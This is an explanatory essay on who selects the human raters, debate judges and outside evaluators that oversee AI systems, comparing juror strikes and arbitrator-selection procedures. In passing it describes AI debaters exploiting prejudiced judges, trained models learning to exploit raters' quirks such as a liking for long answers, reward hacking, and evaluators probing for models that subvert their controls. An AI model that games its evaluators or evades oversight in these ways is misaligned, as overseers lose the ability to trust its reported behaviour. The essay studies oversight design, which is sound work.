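# Letting opposing parties veto human raters and judges in AI oversight

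## What would it mean to let opposing parties veto the people who judge an AI?

AI developers rely partly on human judgment to train and test their systems. Paid raters compare a chatbot's answers, judges decide which of two arguing AI systems is right, and outside evaluators check finished products for errors or political slant. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call such judgments critical at every stage of training a model to behave as people want, from preparing the data to supervising the finished system. Whoever picks the people who make these judgments therefore has some influence over the result. Courts and arbitration bodies have the same problem, and one way they address it is to give both sides of a dispute a say in who decides it. In an American jury trial, for instance, each side may remove a few prospective jurors without explaining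 why. In AI, parties with conflicting stakes in a judgment could likewise question, remove or appoint the people who make it.

### Training on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train a language model on human judgment. It starts after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then see a question with two answers and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change hands.

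A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the formula fits best when A leads by 0.85. If the developer had hired a different hundred raters and only 40 had preferred A, A would trail by 0.41. The arithmetic is the same whether the majority is right or merely reflects who was in the pool from which the developer draws its raters.

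In the last step, the developer trains the AI to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of weight τ for drifting too far from the model it started as. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(d/τ), where d is A's lead over B in score. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and τ is 0.2, a lead of 0.85 makes the odds about 70 to 1, so the trained model gives A roughly 99 times in 100. Training has then turned a 70–30 split among the hundred raters into near-uniform behaviour, which gives people who agree with the 30 a reason to care who the raters were.

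### Debate before a judge

Comparing answers works only if raters can tell which one is better. For questions too hard for raters to judge directly, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning.

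"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had not considered passports can now choose. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as something to test.

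In current work, the judge is often a weaker AI model instead of a person. Some researchers use the word "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this method from debate before a judge. Only debate before a judge raises the question of who should choose the judge.

The choice of judge has worried researchers from the start. Irving and colleagues asked whether people might simply believe whatever they want to hear, and suggested majority votes of randomly chosen judges, extra weight for the better ones, and training, none of which gives the debaters a say in who judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) described debate as an amplifier. It helps a good judge reach correct answers that she could not have found alone, but a debater can exploit a prejudiced judge and leave her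 more wrong than before. The essay favoured looking for ways to identify good judges but warned that any such filter might itself bias the choice. Strikes would let the parties do part of this filtering. Trial lawyers have long believed in the power of jury selection, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a report of debate experiments, opens with their maxim that "the case is won or lost in jury selection."

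### Who the parties could be

Two AI debaters are opposing parties by design. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set-up, tested at Google DeepMind, in which one player solves a mathematics problem and the other attacks the solution. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six verdicts go to the solver, the solver scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so anything that helps one hurts the other. A debater that could veto judges would have a strong incentive to remove whichever one it expected to be hardest to persuade, whether or not the debater was telling the truth.

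A more familiar pair of opposing parties is a developer and an outside critic. After the Washington Post tested ChatGPT for political lean, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed the finding. Its author got similar results with the newspaper's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words. The share of answers giving only left-wing arguments fell to 62 percent without that limit, and to 34 percent without any of the instructions. The dispute was about prompts rather than raters, but it shows how much a tester's choices can affect the result. Neither side in such a dispute is likely to trust a judge the other side picked alone.

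Rival companies also grade one another. In 2025 Anthropic published a test of political bias in its chatbot, Claude, and in competitors' models, using paired prompts, one written from the left and one from the right (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Claude did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company repeated the test on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as grader, and that the two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply was polite but never did what the user had asked. The choice of grader can also affect commercial standing, since *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that the order of competing systems can change when another company's model judges them.

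Opposing parties can also be groups whose values conflict, such as political camps or religious communities. They have no competing product, but millions of people may read the chatbot's answers on subjects where the groups disagree.

### Five forms of control

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about whether abortion should be legal. A campaign for abortion rights and a campaign against abortion both complain that the answer is slanted, and the developer agrees to let one of five candidates judge whether it is even-handed. Alba works for the abortion-rights campaign. Ben has no tie to either campaign but strongly supports abortion rights. Chloe has no firm view, Dan opposes abortion with some exceptions, and Esther opposes it in every case.

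The weakest right the campaigns could have is a challenge for cause, in which a campaign asks a neutral authority to remove a candidate for a stated reason. The anti-abortion campaign challenges Alba because her employer is a party to the dispute, and the authority removes her. The campaign then challenges Ben over his opinions, but the authority keeps him because having an opinion does not prove that he cannot apply a standard fairly. US federal courts use a similar process. A party may bring any number of challenges for cause, but each needs a judge to agree that the juror is partial, unqualified or otherwise unfit (Berris, 2022, *Batson v. Kentucky and Federal Peremptory Challenge Law*).

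Vetting means questioning or testing candidates before anyone accepts them; in jury trials it is called voir dire. Vetting doesn't remove anyone by itself, but it can give a party grounds to object. Suppose the campaigns may ask each candidate to mark a few sample answers, and Esther marks as slanted every answer that even mentions an argument for abortion. The abortion-rights campaign can now give the authority a reason to remove her, which it couldn't have found from her name and occupation.

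A party can strike a candidate without giving a reason. If each campaign gets one strike and all five candidates are on the list, the campaigns will probably remove Alba and Esther, and a random draw will pick among Ben, Chloe and Dan. With two strikes each, they would also remove Ben and Dan, leaving Chloe. The number of strikes therefore affects who is chosen. In federal civil trials, Berris notes, each side ordinarily gets three. The two sides don't always get the same number. In trials for serious crimes that do not carry the death penalty, the defence gets ten and the government six. The law also forbids strikes based on race, ethnicity or gender.

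Under mutual consent, a judge sits only if both parties agree, so each party has unlimited strikes. Chloe becomes the judge if both campaigns accept her. But either campaign could reject all five candidates, and one that expects to lose might do so just to delay the verdict. The rule therefore needs a fallback, such as having the neutral authority appoint a judge after two weeks.

Party appointment gives the parties the most power, because each can put a person on the panel instead of only keeping people off it. The abortion-rights campaign names Alba, the anti-abortion campaign names Esther, and the two appointees agree on Chloe as the third member. Strikes would have removed Alba and Esther first because they are the most partisan candidates, but here they hold two of the three votes. If they vote opposite ways, Chloe decides after hearing from both.

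These examples involve one judge or three, but training can involve far more people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* could not rule out needing tens of thousands of raters to make millions of short judgments. The parties could not interview them all, and striking one rater would hardly matter. At that scale, parties would have to vet the test that raters take or the agency that recruits them.

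### Accuracy, evenness and legitimacy

A selection procedure can succeed or fail by three separate standards. It is accurate if the right answer wins, even-handed if it favours neither side, and legitimate if the losers accept that the result was reached properly.

Suppose two sides have 100 disputes and each is right in 50 of them. One judge makes ten mistakes, all in favour of side A, so A wins 60 and B wins 40. Another judge makes twenty mistakes, ten in each direction, so each side wins 50. Side B would have good reason to veto the first judge, but replacing that judge with the second would lower the share of correct verdicts from 90 to 80 percent. A coin toss would also favour neither side, and it would be right only half the time.

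Counting wins is not enough to measure a judge's evenness, though. If A is right in 80 of the 100 disputes, a perfect judge rules for A 80 times without favouring either side. Measuring evenness means checking which side the judge's mistakes favour, which requires knowing the right answers.

Legitimacy depends on what the parties know and believe as well as on how good the judge is. Side B might reject a flawless judge because A appointed her, or accept a biased one because it helped choose her and never discovers her errors. The US Supreme Court attributed more than one of these aims to strikes in *Swain v. Alabama*, a 1965 case that it later overruled on how racial discrimination must be proved. In the passage that Berris quotes, strikes serve to "eliminate extremes of partiality on both sides" and also to assure the parties that jurors will decide on the evidence. Removing extremes concerns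 how the panel decides, but a procedure could reassure the parties without improving any verdict.

### Facts, values and what "biased" means

The question about the South African president has a right answer, so a rater who keeps preferring wrong answers of a certain kind is plainly biased, and anyone with an answer key can measure by how much. Whether abortion should be legal has no answer key, so calling a rater biased there may mean that her views are more common among the raters than in the population, which is a problem with the pool rather than with her. Or it may mean that she applies a double standard, for example by forgiving in a pro-choice answer what she penalises in its pro-life mirror image. Vetting raters with mirrored answers could catch the double standard, but it wouldn't fix an unrepresentative pool, because every rater in it may be consistent.

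Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, Axios reported. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a measurable one: as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage should approve on both sides. Suppose 80 percent of one camp and 40 percent of the other approve of answer X to a question about abortion, while 65 percent of each approve of answer Y. Y is the neutral answer by this definition. But if a pool of raters had four members of the first camp for every one of the second, X would win with 72 percent approval to Y's 65. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had people rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues and found that high approval on both sides was achievable on every issue.

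Some apparent bias in judges comes from their instructions. In a pilot for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two AI judges scored chatbot replies about abortion on a political scale from 0 to 10. One reply argued for exceptions to a user who wanted none; one judge gave it a 6 and the other a 3. Across the pilot, their scores had a correlation of −0.17. The scoring rule contradicted itself because it defined a reply's lean partly relative to the user's position and partly in absolute terms. After the researchers rewrote the rule, the correlation rose to 0.73, and the two judges scored within a point of each other on 87 percent of replies. A party that vetoed one of the judges after the pilot would have blamed the judge for a badly written rule.

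Raters seldom get separate questions about facts and values. When asked only which answer is "better", they weigh both together, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out. Some factual questions are also so hard that experts disagree about them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment should count as evidence that an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Methods such as debate generally assume that one person can judge each such step correctly. When experts disagree and nobody can look up the answer, a losing party can call the judge biased, and there is no direct way to check that claim.

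## Who chooses the people who judge AI systems today, and does the choice change the result?

Developers usually choose the people who judge their AI systems. They recruit the raters, set the tests that candidates must pass and write the instructions. They also hire or invite the outside organisations that examine finished models. This is like a jury trial in which only one side can question and reject potential jurors. How much the choice changes the result depends on how often other people would have judged differently.

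### How developers screen raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI recruited candidates through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave them four tests.

In the first test, candidates marked pieces of text as sensitive if they could stir strong negative feelings, including political material. OpenAI's researchers had marked the same texts, and they measured how often each candidate agreed with them. In the second, candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. In the third, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive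 speech about. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to assemble a team that could spot offensive content across many topics and groups.

The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement on the first two tests and an average grade of 6 on the third. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by their own judgment, using anonymised results.

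Other developers have screened raters in similar ways. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers sometimes also select the best-performing raters, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters". Both standard criteria favor candidates whose judgments match other people's, and the developer chooses those people.

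An agreement test can therefore screen out a viewpoint without anyone intending it. Suppose a test has 40 comparisons, ten of them political, and candidates must match the researchers on at least 30 to pass. Two equally careful candidates each match the researchers on 24 of the 30 ordinary comparisons. The first shares the researchers' politics, matches them on eight of the political comparisons and passes with 32. The second matches them on only three and fails with 27. To pass, she would have needed to match them on 27 of the ordinary comparisons, while the first candidate needed only 22.

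The effect was probably smaller than this for InstructGPT's ranking test, which used prompts from OpenAI's customers. Only about 8 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and about 1 percent asked for a moral judgment. At that rate, a 40-question test would include about three questions of opinion, and a candidate who disagreed with the researchers on all three would lose less than eight points. The test of sensitive speech is a greater worry because the researchers deliberately included charged material, and people from different political camps may well disagree about whether a given remark is offensive.

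Nineteen of the raters who were selected answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent, and Americans 17 percent. A critic could fairly call this group unrepresentative of the people who would use the model, although we can't tell from the survey whether older or less educated raters would have ranked the answers differently. The sample is also so small that each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

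Each of these raters had more influence than the number of raters suggests. They ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair within the ranking. A ranking of nine answers therefore produced 36 comparisons, all reflecting one person's taste.

OpenAI also set the raters' criteria, and changed them partway. While collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same rater, following instructions both times, might prefer a fluent answer with one false claim over a vaguer answer with none in training, then prefer the vaguer answer in the evaluation, and letting parties veto raters would not have changed this.

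### How often do raters disagree?

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), measured how often people agreed on which of two summaries was better. Random choices would agree half the time. On the comparisons the researchers had studied most, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time (±4 points). Across the training data, raters agreed with one another 72 percent of the time.

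These figures are a problem for anyone who screens raters by their agreement with experts. On this task, a strict 75 percent cutoff might well have excluded a typical researcher if another researcher had done the marking.

An agreement rate like 72 percent is also hard to interpret, because either carelessness or a real difference of taste could produce it. If every rater slips at random on one comparison in six, two raters agree when both are right (25 times in 36) or when both slip (once in 36), which makes 72 percent. If nobody slips, but one rater in six always prefers the opposite answer to the rest, two raters drawn at random also agree 26 times in 36.

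Taking the majority verdict of three raters doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because under both, the majority should agree with a researcher from the same population about 78 percent of the time. The project tried this where it had enough shared comparisons, and agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent, which is consistent with both explanations.

The effect of strikes depends heavily on why raters disagree. If disagreement comes from random slips, all raters are equally good and there is no reason to remove any of them. If it comes from a minority with settled views, removing that minority would raise agreement to 100 percent, and the data would look clean to the developer even though it left out a sixth of the population. Telling these cases apart requires following the same raters across many comparisons and checking whether their disagreements form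 a pattern.

One hint comes from the summarisation project, whose researchers tried leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement rates and found that it did not help. That is roughly what one would expect if the low scores came mostly from bad luck or hard comparisons. But I would not apply the result to questions about abortion or immigration, where people are much more likely to differ consistently.

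Averages also hide patterns that appear only when many people rate the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a data set from Meta in which at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Two thirds of its comparisons are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English.

To see why ten raters help, suppose ten raters judge each of five prompts, splitting nine to one on four of them and five to five on the fifth. Two raters picked at random agree 80 percent of the time on each of the first four prompts and 44 percent of the time on the fifth. The average is 73 percent, about what the summarisation project measured. Changing a rater or two would not change which answer wins on the first four prompts, but removing a single rater would break the tie on the fifth.

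Even when nobody tries to tilt the panel, the result on a close question can depend on who happens to be on it. If the population prefers answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, a single random rater will pick B 40 percent of the time, a majority of three will pick it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 27 percent. If the population splits five to one, a majority of nine will pick the less popular answer less than 1 percent of the time. The choice of raters therefore matters most when opinion is nearly even, as it is on many of the political questions that campaigns complain about.

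Raters are also limited to the answers they are shown. Community Alignment found that a language model's answers to the same prompt, sampled in the standard way, tend to be too similar for training to pick up people's varied preferences. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same position, a rater who rejects that position can't vote for a different one, no matter who chose her as a rater. The paper also found that deliberately generating answers that differ from one another made varied preferences easier to learn. A political camp that wanted to influence a chatbot might gain more from helping to decide which answers raters compare than from vetoing a few raters.

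The developer's choice of raters can also distort the test of the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used raters hired through Scale AI for both training and the final evaluation, and called this "perilous". The researchers had explained the task to the raters with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. A model trained to please a group of people will probably please them in the test as well, including by exploiting their quirks. If those raters are too easily impressed by long answers, the model learns to write long answers and scores well. A second group, chosen by someone else, would be more likely to notice this flaw.

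### Who picks the outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators are few enough that opposing parties could realistically vet each one by name. At present the companies do the choosing.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations.

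Anthropic wants evaluators to have independence and expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. It considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A critic might well accept both criteria, but Anthropic wrote them and also decides who meets them.

Anthropic's evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself had said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should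 see or how they should report it.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities within that run.

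In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the partners as credible but argued that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He also thought that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. In a court, such a history could be grounds for a challenge for cause. The refusal might equally count in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI and its critics have no neutral authority to weigh the two readings.

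The US government's current plan also lets AI companies hire their own auditors, though these may still turn out to be strict. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. In December the Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which reported that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. An independent committee of each company's board is then to review whether the company has kept to the accord, with a first meeting planned by the end of January 2027.

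### OpenAI's veto over its assessors' staff

One of these arrangements already contains something close to a party veto. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee who will work on its premises, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

This right is partly a challenge for cause and partly a strike, because there are recognised grounds for objecting but OpenAI decides for itself whether they hold. Suppose Transluce proposes a researcher who has harshly criticised OpenAI in public, and OpenAI rejects her over confidentiality. The staff will handle unreleased models and private documents, so the concern might be sincere, but it might also be an excuse, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

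Transluce can contest some decisions. Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce describes the committee as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is still within OpenAI's own structure. OpenAI's critics have no matching right under the terms to object to anyone on the team.

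Transluce has protected its independence in other ways. It takes no payment for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce also keeps editorial control of its report and plans to list the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can still affect the result after the evaluators are in place. It decides whether to grant each request for more access, and it can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so those results reach the board committee but not the public. Under a further restriction quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm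 something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

A critic who won the right to veto evaluators would gain little if the company kept all these other powers, because even a hostile evaluator can't report on a model she has not seen.

### Could another evaluator have reached a different verdict?

In one recent case, two parties looked at much the same evidence and disagreed. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR examined a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's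 early warning threshold, so the answer on that point depended on who was judging.

Anthropic gave METR access, and METR published its disagreement. This also counts against the suspicion that a company will only choose evaluators who agree with it. But we can't tell from one case how other evaluators would behave, particularly those who rely on the company for income.

A company can get a favourable report without hiring a dishonest evaluator. Suppose five competent evaluators would each give an honest estimate of the chance that a model has crossed some danger threshold, and their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company picks one at random, it should expect an estimate of 50 percent. If it can predict all five and hires the most lenient, it should expect about 38 percent, which is 12 points lower. The gain comes entirely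 from the company's information advantage, its better knowledge of how each candidate is likely to decide, so a company that couldn't tell the five apart would gain nothing from choosing.

Readers often cannot correct for this, because they cannot see the evidence and judge it for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where redactions had affected them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent evaluator might have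 interpreted the same evidence differently, and the public could not have told which was right.

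## Which judge is left when both sides strike names from a list?

A company that can predict five evaluators' views can hire the most lenient one, unless a critic can also strike names. Suppose the five evaluators in the earlier example put the chance that a model has crossed the danger threshold at 38, 45, 50, 55 and 62 percent. The company wants the lowest estimate and the critic wants the highest. If each strikes two names, the company removes the evaluators at 55 and 62, the critic removes those at 38 and 45, and the evaluator at 50 is left.

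Arbitration has several procedures for striking names from a list, which differ mainly in whether the parties act in turn or at the same time. This difference matters little when the two sides have exactly opposite preferences, but when they agree about some of the candidates, a badly chosen procedure can leave them with someone neither side wanted.

### Three ways to choose one judge

Under alternate strikes, the parties take turns removing one name until a single candidate is left, and a coin toss decides who starts.

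Under veto-rank, both sides receive the same list, usually with an odd number of names. Each side simultaneously strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. With five names, each side strikes two and ranks three. The agency discards every name that either side struck and appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined rank, drawing lots if there is a tie. *An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators* (Bloom and Cavanagh, 1986) lists the three most common ways of selecting arbitrators as veto-rank, alternate strikes, and the rotating panel, in which arbitrators on a standing list take cases in turn.

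Under shortlisting, one party names just over half of the candidates and the other picks the judge from that shortlist. The economists de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight developed it as an alternative to veto-rank in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), and at the time nobody used it in practice.

All three procedures lead to the evaluator at 50. When the parties take turns, the company strikes 62, the critic 38, the company 55 and the critic 45. With a shortlist, the company offers its three favourites (38, 45 and 50) and the critic picks 50.

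This happens because a cautious party can always secure its own median candidate or someone better. If it strikes its two worst of the five candidates, whoever remains must be one of its top three. If it writes the shortlist, it can offer only its top three. If it picks from a shortlist of three, at least one of its top three will be there, because only two candidates fall outside them. When the two sides' rankings are exactly opposite, the median candidate is the only one in both top threes, so neither side can do better unless the other makes a mistake.

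Picking one of the same five evaluators at random would also give an estimate of 50 percent on average. But with the bell curve from the earlier example, a randomly picked evaluator's estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with about 5.4 for the middle evaluator's. Strikes therefore make an extreme verdict less likely without changing the average.

But the median depends on who is on the list. If the company wrote a list of five evaluators with estimates between 36 and 44 percent, the critic could strike the two most lenient and still end up with someone around 40. In arbitration, the agency writes the list instead. The median evaluator is also not necessarily the best. If the evaluator who estimated 62 percent had found a flaw that the other four missed, the company would still strike her first.

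### How both sides' last choice can win

Opponents often share some preferences. Arbitrators differ in fees, expertise and speed as well as leanings, as de Clippel and colleagues point out, and both sides may want to avoid someone slow or incompetent.

Suppose side A ranks five candidates a, b, c, d, e, from best to worst, and side B ranks them d, c, b, a, e. Under veto-rank, an honest A strikes d and e, and an honest B strikes a and e. That leaves b and c. A prefers b and B prefers c, so the two candidates have equal combined ranks and the agency draws lots.

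Both sides have now struck e, when one strike would have been enough. If A trusts B to strike e, A can strike c and d instead, and b wins for certain. If B trusts A to strike e, B can strike a and b, and c wins for certain. But if both sides do this, they remove everyone except e, who gets the job.

| | B strikes a and e | B strikes a and b |
|---|---|---|
| **A strikes d and e** | b or c, by lot | c |
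| **A strikes c and d** | b | e |

The draw between b and c assumes that both sides rank honestly. A could also strike d and e but rank b first and c last. If B is honest, b then wins on combined rank, with no risk that e is chosen. But B can do the same for c, and if both do, b and c tie again. If B strikes a and e, A can be sure of b, however B ranks the others, only by striking both c and d.

The gamble is more attractive to A the less likely B is to gamble too. Suppose a side's first choice is worth $1 to it, its second 75 cents, and so on down to nothing for its last. Let p be the chance that B gambles, and assume that b and c tie if neither side gambles. Striking d and e is then worth 0.625 − 0.125p dollars to A on average, and the gamble is worth 0.75 − 0.75p. The gamble is therefore worth more whenever p is below 20 percent.

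Taking turns removes this danger for parties that plan ahead. Suppose A starts. It strikes d, B strikes a, and A strikes c. Only b and e are left, so B strikes e. A gets b, as it would have from a successful gamble, but without risking e. If both sides had struck their worst remaining name each time, A would have wasted its first strike on e and ended up with c. A therefore has to think through all four moves to benefit from going first.

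Shortlisting takes only two moves. A's favourite among B's top three candidates (d, c and b) is b, so A offers b together with B's two worst, a and e, and B takes b. If B goes first, it offers c, its favourite among A's top three, together with d and e, and A takes c. Whoever goes first gets its second choice, and the other side gets its third.

This is an advantage for the first mover, but tossing a coin to decide who moves first can make it fair. The toss gives b and c an equal chance of winning, as honest veto-rank does. The only way e can win is if the side making the final choice acts against its own preferences.

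### What simultaneous procedures cannot guarantee

In their theoretical work, de Clippel and colleagues set two standards for a procedure. The choice should be efficient, meaning that no other candidate would suit both sides better, and each side should like it at least as much as its median candidate. Veto-rank meets both standards if everyone is honest. The question is what happens if the sides act strategically and reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own strikes and rankings alone.

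Veto-rank can fail even then. Suppose A ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e and B ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Candidate b is a natural compromise, since both sides rank b second. But if A strikes e and b while B strikes a and b, c wins, although both sides prefer b. Neither side can fix this by withdrawing its own strike on b, because the other's would remain.

The problem isn't specific to veto-rank. The paper proves that no simultaneous procedure can guarantee a single result, even a lottery, that always meets both standards. The proof uses three pairs of rankings:

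- A ranks a, b, c, d, e and B ranks them in reverse. Only c is at least the median for both sides, so c must win.
- A ranks c, a, e, b, d and B ranks them in reverse. Now e must win.
- A ranks c, e, a, b, d and B ranks e, c, a, b, d.

Suppose that, with the third pair of rankings, the parties reuse the strategies that produce c for the first pair. Every candidate that A or B ranked below c before is still below c, so if neither side could gain by changing its strategy before, neither can now. This makes c an equilibrium result. The same argument, starting from the second pair, makes e one too. The procedure is supposed to give one definite result but here has two, and A will aim for c while B aims for e.

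Allowing several acceptable results does not help if the procedure involves no lottery. A 1978 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler shows that any such two-party procedure whose equilibria are all efficient must let one party dictate the choice, even if the other side ranks that choice last.

Having the parties act in turn avoids this problem. Shortlisting, which takes two steps, meets both standards if the first party anticipates the second's choice. According to de Clippel and colleagues, any other two-step procedure that always meets both standards, whichever party starts, must pick the same judges as shortlisting. They also proved that when the parties act strategically, no procedure, simultaneous or sequential, can reliably reproduce the results veto-rank would give if they were honest.

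*A solution to the two-person implementation problem* (Laslier, Núñez and Sanver, 2021) later offered a partial way around the result for simultaneous procedures. Both sides still strike names simultaneously, but they no longer rank the candidates, and the winner is drawn at random from whoever is left. When both sides strike the same name, an extra name stays in the draw, which gives them a reason to avoid duplicates. With five candidates and two strikes each, an equilibrium therefore leaves exactly one candidate, and each of the other four has been struck by only one side. If A had struck someone it preferred to the winner, it could have done better by striking the winner instead. So B must have struck everyone A prefers to the winner, and A must have struck everyone B prefers, which means that no other candidate would suit both sides better.

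This rules out the case in which both sides strike the compromise candidate. But e could still be appointed in the earlier example, because there are still two equilibria and each side may choose its strikes to reach the one it prefers.

### What happened in the laboratory

De Clippel and colleagues ran an experiment with 158 undergraduates at New York University to see how people actually behave. Seventy of them used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting. The students played 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time, and each pair chose one of five options. An option paid a player $1, 75 cents, 50 cents, 25 cents or nothing, depending on its place in that player's ranking. The rankings changed every ten rounds, and both players could see them. Participants kept everything they earned, plus $10 for turning up.

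The table shows how often veto-rank players were honest, and how often each procedure produced a bad result. A result is bad if it was inefficient or below either player's median. One player always ranked the options a, b, c, d, e.

| Other player's ranking | Honest play, veto-rank | Bad results, veto-rank | Bad results, shortlisting | Bad results if players chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
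| e, d, c, b, a | 50% | 27% | 18% | 80% |
| b, a, c, d, e | 43% | 9% | 3% | 60% |
| c, b, a, d, e | 31% | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| e, c, a, b, d | 26% | 21% | 10% | 60% |

Most of the veto-rank players were dishonest at least when it could help them, and their choices were far from random. When the players disagreed only about which of a and b was better, 69 percent of the dishonest choices were a best response to an honest opponent. The same reasoning can lead both sides to leave e on the list. But veto-rank produced a bad result in only 9 percent of those games, partly because two dishonest players do not always interfere with each other.

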